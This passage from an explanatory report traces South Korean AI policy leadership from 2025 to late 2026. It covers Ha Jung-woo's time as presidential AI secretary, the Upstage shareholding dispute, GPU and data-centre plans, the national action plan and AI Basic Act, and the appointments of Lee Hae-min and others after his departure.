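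Upstage was one of the five, and Ha owned shares in it at the time. The company had made him an adviser on AI education in 2021, with Naver's permission, and granted him 10,000 shares that he would fully own only after six years. On 11 August 2025, a week after the ministry chose Upstage, he returned 4,444 of them to its chief executive for 100 won each, DigitalToday reported. Common shares were then trading at around 70,000 won, so those he returned were worth about 310 million won. He put the other 5,556 in a blind trust.

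The matter became an election issue in May 2026, after Ha had left office. Hong Jong-ki, a lawyer close to Ha's opponent Han Dong-hoon, suspected that the chief executive was only holding the shares until Ha could take them back. Han said the government's selection of Upstage while Ha was the president's AI secretary was a serious conflict of interest, according to The Korea Times' *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy*. Upstage answered that the shareholder agreement required Ha to return any shares he had not yet earned, and that the company could use them only to recruit and pay staff. Ha's campaign called the claims groundless in a statement quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage*.

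Upstage's explanation addresses Hong's suspicion better than it addresses Han's complaint. If the company's description of the contract is accurate, the low price was the agreed one. But Ha still held a financial stake in an applicant on the day the ministry chose it. There is no evidence that he influenced the choice, and he may have had no part in it.

### Chips and foreign deals

Lee Jae Myung had promised 50,000 GPUs and 100 trillion won of public and private investment in AI before he appointed Ha, so neither figure is evidence of Ha's influence. By December 2025 the government had secured 13,000 GPUs through a supplementary budget. Ha said start-ups and universities would begin using them in the first half of 2026, through credits or vouchers for a set amount of computing time. This was close to the lending scheme he had called for, although the science ministry was designing the system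 and deciding how to allocate the GPUs.

Companies such as Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver were getting far more chips, 260,000 from Nvidia. In *Ha Jungwoo, Chief AI Officer, Interview with Asia Business Daily*, Ha said the government couldn't tell the companies how to use them but could make the investment less risky by creating demand through vouchers and public projects.

Buying so many chips from one American supplier is awkward for a policy of independence. Ha's answer was to buy Nvidia's chips now, which he compared to buying a ticket to enter the competition, while supporting Korean AI chips that could reduce South Korea's dependence later. He agreed that public bodies should be early customers for the Korean chips, but left the method and timing to the ministries.

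The main foreign project he described was in the United Arab Emirates, which was planning AI data centres with a total capacity of five gigawatts. One gigawatt was already under way, and the Emirati government and its state-owned AI company, G42, had proposed developing the other four with South Korea. The two governments had a broad agreement, and Ha expected working groups to start in January 2026 and decide by the middle of the year which companies would take part. He said it was still crucial to turn this and the government's partnerships with OpenAI, Nvidia and the investment firm BlackRock into concrete contracts and investments.

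### The committee and the action plan

Ha had argued in *AI War 2.0* that nobody in the government had enough authority over AI. He wanted a new ministry for AI and digital innovation with its own budget, because presidential secretaries "are only assistants" and someone else had to take responsibility for carrying out policy. Promoting the science minister to deputy prime minister would mean nothing, he wrote, without real power over budgets and other ministries. The government made that promotion in October 2025 but did not create the new ministry. Much of the coordination fell to Ha, who was himself a presidential secretary.

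The new National AI Strategy Committee launched on 8 September 2025 and set the direction for a national action plan the same day. Over the next three months, its eight subcommittees and six task forces held about 100 meetings and an overnight debate, according to the committee. Ha chaired the council of ministries' chief AI officers, which also discussed the plan before the committee finished a draft in November. The committee then explained the draft to 330 organisations and took public comments.

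The final version came out in February 2026, with 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Nearly every recommendation has a ministry in charge and a deadline. The science ministry leads 121 of them, the education ministry 32 and the industry ministry 31. The science ministry has until the end of 2028 to obtain at least 50,000 advanced GPUs. The target in Ha's book was ten times as high, with a deadline two years later.

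In the book, Ha called for a national superintelligence research institute where the best researchers could concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The plan recommends that the science ministry open an institute with almost the same name by the end of 2026 to develop AGI and other advanced AI. This is probably the clearest trace of Ha's ideas in the plan, although the book had two authors and other people on the committee may have wanted the same thing.

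The council was also meant to make ministries keep to the plan. The committee's vice-chair said in Finejin's *Korea confident in AI sovereignty* that the committee would monitor progress through a council "centered on AI senior secretary Ha Jung-woo". Ha had little time to do this. The first 81 recommendations were due by the end of March 2026, and by 29 April he had left to run in a parliamentary by-election in Busan, which he lost. It is unclear how many of the 81 the ministries had completed by the time Ha left. DigitalToday reported concerns that his departure would disrupt the government's main AI policies.

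### The AI Basic Act and AI safety

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Ha took office, and the law came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires safety measures for high-performance AI systems and sets separate duties for "high-impact" ones. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall into both groups.

Ha had wanted a more modest law. At a seminar in July 2024, he supported a basic act but suggested building it step by step, according to *Naver's Ha Jung-woo* in The Asia Business Daily. A month later, he told MLex that the government and parliament should concentrate on narrower laws to promote the industry and educate users rather than on an all-encompassing one.

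Three days after Ha's appointment, *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the science ministry had proposed suspending the Act's fines. The ministry had probably prepared the proposal before Ha could influence it. In November it announced a grace period of at least one year. An opinion article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that the delay and the narrow scope of the detailed rules left the law with little force. Still, 98 percent of the South Korean AI start-ups surveyed by Startup Alliance had no practical system for complying (The Financial News, 2026). The grace period fits Ha's earlier preference for light rules, but his view of it while in office is unclear.

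In office, Ha spoke more about security and trust than about AI safety. In the December interviews, he mostly used "security" to mean having a supplier that a country could rely on. He also described an "AI-based society" in which everyone would have a basic right to use AI in areas such as welfare, health care and education. He did not discuss misuse or loss of control. A month earlier, he was due to give an online talk on national strategy that would discuss public trust and "responsible" AI, according to the US-Asia Technology Management Center's notice, *Toward Asia’s AI Capital* (2025).

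The action plan goes further than Ha did in those interviews. It requires the science ministry to set up continuous checks of the new Korean models by the end of 2026. By then, the ministry and the privacy regulator must also work out how to stop AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, from malfunctioning or exceeding their authority. The intelligence service has until mid-2027 to set up a system for outside experts to attack public-sector AI and find its weaknesses. It must also prepare for AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Ha's council discussed the draft plan, but it is unclear who proposed these measures, and he left before any of their deadlines.

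## Who has led AI policy since Ha left in April 2026?

Ha's post was vacant for four months after he resigned. During that time the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, did much of the coordinating, and the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, made the public case for AI policy. Lee Hae-min has been the senior secretary since 1 September 2026. Ha has returned to government in a higher-ranking job, as standing (full-time) vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee.

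### Four months without a senior secretary

Ha left on 29 April to run for the president's Democratic Party in the Busan Buk-gap by-election. On 6 May the party also recruited Im Mun-yeong, then the committee's standing vice-chair, as 박 reported in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (2026). Im ran in Gwangju and won on 3 June, the same day Ha lost.

Bae took over Im's duties on 14 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026), whose headline gets his name wrong. At his first meeting he reviewed the action plan's progress in the first quarter and heard that 288 of its 326 recommendations were on schedule. That figure is weak evidence of the vacancy's effect, because Ha was still in office during the quarter. It is also based partly on the ministries' assessments of their own work.

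The search for Ha's successor was confused. On 17 June, 장 (2026) reported in *AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다* that the Presidential Office had all but settled on Lee Ki-hyuk, who ran Amazon Web Services' work with South Korean start-ups. Some people in the industry worried about a conflict of interest, because Amazon Web Services is an American cloud company and the government wanted Korean alternatives to foreign technology. 장 also named Ha as a favourite for minister of small businesses, but reported two days later that Ha would become the committee's vice-chair instead.

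On 21 June Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, announced three new senior secretaries, none of them for AI. According to the news site Pressian, he told reporters that no decision on the AI post had been confirmed and declined to comment on the story about Ha. That story proved right ten weeks later. Lee Ki-hyuk never got the job, and it is unclear why.

Soon after the by-elections, on 8 June, 박 reported critics' fears that a long vacancy would make South Korea lose momentum in AI. By 6 August, the hundredth day of the vacancy, people in the industry and universities had stopped hearing even rumours about candidates, and 박 wrote that policies and overseas projects were struggling. Those projects may have included the data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Ha had expected the two governments to choose companies for them by the middle of the year.

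The largest domestic projects went ahead anyway. The National Assembly passed a law to promote AI data centres in May, and the science ministry started work on the national AI computing centre. On 29 June the president announced three "mega-projects", costing 1,558 trillion won, to turn three regions outside the capital into centres of advanced industry (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*). The projects cover chips, data centres and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines).

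Kim Yong-beom spoke for the government when the science ministry set out its "AI for Everyone" programme on 21 July. *AI access is now basic right, presidential aide says* (Bahk, 2026) reports that he wrote on Facebook that access to AI "should now be regarded as a basic right". He argued that AI would increasingly determine who could learn, work and prosper. He compared computing power to a fishing rod because it helps people produce something, whereas cash helps them consume. He said the state should clear the obstacles that companies can't overcome alone and "then step back". Ha had called the use of AI a basic right the previous December, so Kim was continuing an existing policy.

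Under the programme, the ministry plans to offer a free chatbot and AI agents for public services in 2026, followed by personal assistants from 2027. Companies that join get publicly funded GPUs. They must keep the essential functions free even after that computing power runs out, but may charge for premium features. They may use foreign models only where Korean ones aren't adequate. The promise of permanently free services fits poorly with Kim's pledge to step back, since the companies will have to pay for them with what they earn from other customers.

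The vacancy may have weakened coordination between ministries, but it probably didn't disrupt the big projects, which the ministry runs. ZDNet Korea reported that the council of chief AI officers, which the senior secretary chairs, did not meet between January and October. Ha was still in office for the first three months of that gap, so the vacancy can't explain all of it.

On the day he returned, Ha said that Bae's work had kept the committee's tasks moving, according to inews24. He also told inews24 that some tasks needing quick action had not advanced enough while the posts were empty, but he didn't name them.

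### The appointments of 30 August

The president filled both posts on 30 August in a reshuffle that also replaced six ministers. At the same time, he created a third post to carry out the mega-projects and gave it to Lee Won-ju, who ran energy transition policy at the climate ministry, according to MLex's *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (2026). 장 interpreted this as a way to free Lee Hae-min from managing individual projects. If so, the senior AI secretary does not run the government's largest investments in AI infrastructure.

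Lee Hae-min, born in 1973, studied computer science at Sogang University and joined Google's Korean office in 2007 as a product manager. She worked on Korean speech recognition, mobile search and the launch of Android phones in South Korea, and later on Google Search at the company's US headquarters. In 2022 she left to become chief product officer at Opensurvey, a Korean data company. The Rebuilding Korea Party, a small party in the same progressive camp as the Democratic Party, recruited her in 2024, and she entered the National Assembly that year through its party list, ZDNet Korea reported.

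In parliament she argued that a strong AI industry needs data centres, electricity and software as well as good models. In January 2026 she introduced a bill that treated AI data centres as strategic assets for the economy and national security. The National Assembly merged it with similar bills and passed the combined law in May, to take effect in March 2027. She says she also helped to pass the AI Basic Act.

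Her most distinctive proposal is a bill she introduced with Lee Ju-hee of the Democratic Party on 14 August, about two weeks before her appointment. It would let the government charge a levy on companies whose use of AI substantially affects jobs or replaces workers' tasks, and the money would help pay for retraining and finding new work. The bill is much more interventionist than anything Ha proposed for the labour market. It is unclear whether she has pressed the government to adopt it since taking office.

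On her appointment, she said she wanted to "raise national strength by one level through AI" and make noticeable changes in industry and services. She also wrote that it was time to recover from divisions in the democratic camp and offered to act as a bridge. Kim (2026) reports in *Lee Hae-min on nomination as Cheong Wa Dae AI chief* that supporters of the two parties had been quarrelling over a possible merger, and that some observers thought the president had chosen her to help unite them.

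That reading is plausible, particularly as she raised the quarrel herself. But few lawmakers had comparable experience of the technology industry, so it doesn't make her a token choice. 장 reported doubts about whether a politician from another party could win agreement from the ministries and the ruling party. 장 also reported concern that parliament would lose one of its best-informed members on AI just as it had to write follow-up laws to the AI Basic Act.

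The opposition called the reshuffle a search for scapegoats because Kim Yong-beom kept his job, Hwang reported. It blamed him for losses that small investors had suffered on a new kind of leveraged fund.

### Ha's return and the Mythos 5 export control

Ha held his first press conference as vice-chair on 31 August. He warned that countries could lose access to the best AI models, citing an export control the United States placed in June on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. He said similar controls could be imposed at any time, according to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos models had already alarmed security specialists by finding software flaws that people had missed for 27 years. Ha expected more controls as models became better at hacking.

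The episode strengthened his case for sovereign AI by giving him a real example of the kind of restriction he had previously described as a possibility. He accepted that South Korea would not need its own frontier models (models as capable as the world's best) if foreign open models were good enough. But he told inews24 that a gap in access to the strongest AI would become a gap in nearly every industry.

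It is a reasonable argument for wanting such a model, but it doesn't show that South Korea can build one. In January the science ministry accepted that the Korean teams still trailed the leaders. A government that restricts AI models could also restrict the Nvidia chips that those teams train on. Ha partly acknowledged this when he said that depending on one chip supplier was itself a risk and that he wanted to use more Korean AI chips.

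The export control had not yet led to a new programme. Asked about a separate project to build a frontier model, Ha said the committee would wait for the science ministry's plans. The clearest practical response to Mythos was in security. According to inews24, the committee had a special group following the issue and was working on a permanent system for finding, reporting and fixing software flaws with the help of AI, starting with a trial. That work followed the release of Mythos, so it isn't evidence that the June control changed policy.

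Ha also called for a review of the national foundation model project, the competition that had been the main test of his ideas. The ministry had eliminated Motif Technologies in the second round, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif challenged the decision, and Ha declined to take sides. He wanted to know whether the competition was still a good way to catch up with the leading models, and how its results would spread through industry.

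A week later he was more critical, saying that both rounds had shown shortcomings and that experts from the ministry and the committee would revise the criteria, the evaluation methods and the way the project was run (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*). His involvement may revive the complaint about his Upstage shares, though it is unclear whether he still owns any.

His most immediate concern on 31 August was permits for data centres, which he said took too long to obtain. He promised to look at the rules and at cooperation between the ministries involved. Ha told Ahn that he wanted South Korea to become an "exporter of intelligence" that sells AI services running on Korean chips and models, rather than simply renting out data centres. He thought only the United States and China could leave AI competition to private companies. In other countries, he said, the state should provide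 laws and money while companies did the research and development.

He said the support would end once enough people paid for the "AI for Everyone" services. Data from users would improve the models, and better models would attract more users. For 2027 the ministry has planned 250 billion won for the three groups of companies in the programme, led by Kakao, KT and SK Telecom. Of this, 170 billion won is for GPUs, according to ZDNet Korea.

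### The vice-chair and the senior secretary

Ha now outranks his successor, Lee Hae-min, because the committee's vice-chair has the rank of a minister and a senior secretary has the rank of a vice minister. But she reports to the policy chief, not to Ha, who runs the committee day to day.

Ha described the AI secretary's office as purely a staff organisation that plans important national projects and helps the ministries carry them out. He expected Lee Hae-min to contribute most on policy and legislation. He told inews24 that the committee was the body that got things done, because ministers and leading experts sat on it together. He had made a similar complaint in *AI War 2.0*, before his ten months as a presidential secretary, that such secretaries are only assistants.

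The division of work is less clear than that. According to *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* (Jie, 2026), the presidential office handles long-term planning and monitors how policies are carried out. Yet Ha also said on 31 August that the committee would set strategy and settle disputes between ministries.

All three leaders have used the phrase "control tower" for their own role. Bae promised in May to provide stable leadership as "the AI control tower". Lee Hae-min said on 30 August that she would be a control tower for the national AI strategy. A day later Ha called the committee the highest control tower for AI policy, as 안 reported in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"* (2026). Some of this is just the language of inaugural statements, but a ministry that disagrees with one leader could reasonably take its case to another.

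The committee can put pressure on ministries in two ways. The government's annual assessment of their performance now includes their work on AI, and the committee can give the budget ministry its opinion on AI spending. The budget ministry still decides, so Ha's new post is fairly weak by the standard of his own book, which called for real power over budgets.

He did gain an experienced official on 21 September, when the science ministry sent Kim Kyung-man, who had managed both the foundation model project and "AI for Everyone", to run the committee's support staff. Eom Yeol, who had worked on AI promotion and guidelines for trustworthy AI, took over Kim Kyung-man's job at the ministry, ZDNet Korea reported.

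### Lee Hae-min in office

Lee Hae-min's first prominent act was to reconvene the council of chief AI officers on 2 October. She leads it jointly with Ha, who was abroad that day, according to ZDNet Korea. At the meeting she asked the officers to find joint projects themselves and be frank about their difficulties. It is too early to tell whether the council has settled any disputes as a result.

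Her clearest remarks on safety came on 1 November, at a public forum where about 200 citizens discussed how the government should protect and use personal data. She said that safety and trust were a foundation for innovation and did not slow it down, just as a powerful car is only worthwhile if it has good brakes. She added that AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks as an agent, so people had to be able to decide how much of their personal information it could use. She said those limits should start from citizens' rights and public agreement, ZDNet Korea reported.

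She went further here than Ha did in his December 2025 interviews by connecting the growing independence of AI systems with the need for human control. But she was discussing privacy, and her views on the misuse of powerful models, or on losing control of them, remain unclear. The action plan gives her a reason to return to agents, because its measures for controlling them are due by the end of 2026.

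Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of the AI Safety Institute, said on 19 November that the risks of AI were only beginning and that even people who never used it could become victims. He argued that a state that had decided to turn the country into an AI society also had to give people somewhere to take their new worries, according to ZDNet Korea.

### Changes around the senior secretary

Two of the officials Lee Hae-min works with most closely were replaced in her first months. Ha Joon-kyung reportedly became chief of staff for policy in October, which would make him her direct superior. He was an economics professor at Hanyang University before he joined the president's staff in June 2025, according to The Korea Times, and had since been the senior secretary for economic growth.

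Kim Woo-chang, the National AI Policy Secretary, left on 1 November. The Electronic Times reported that Kim had previously headed the graduate school of knowledge service engineering at KAIST, a leading science university.

Lee Ji-su, who started the next day, has a doctorate in industrial and systems engineering from Georgia Tech and taught at Purdue University before joining Samsung Electronics in 2015. Lee Ji-su led Samsung's work to build AI into the interface of Galaxy phones and reportedly helped develop the version of the Bixby voice assistant that the company announced in 2018. 문 pointed out that people from the technology industry now hold both of the Blue House's main AI posts.
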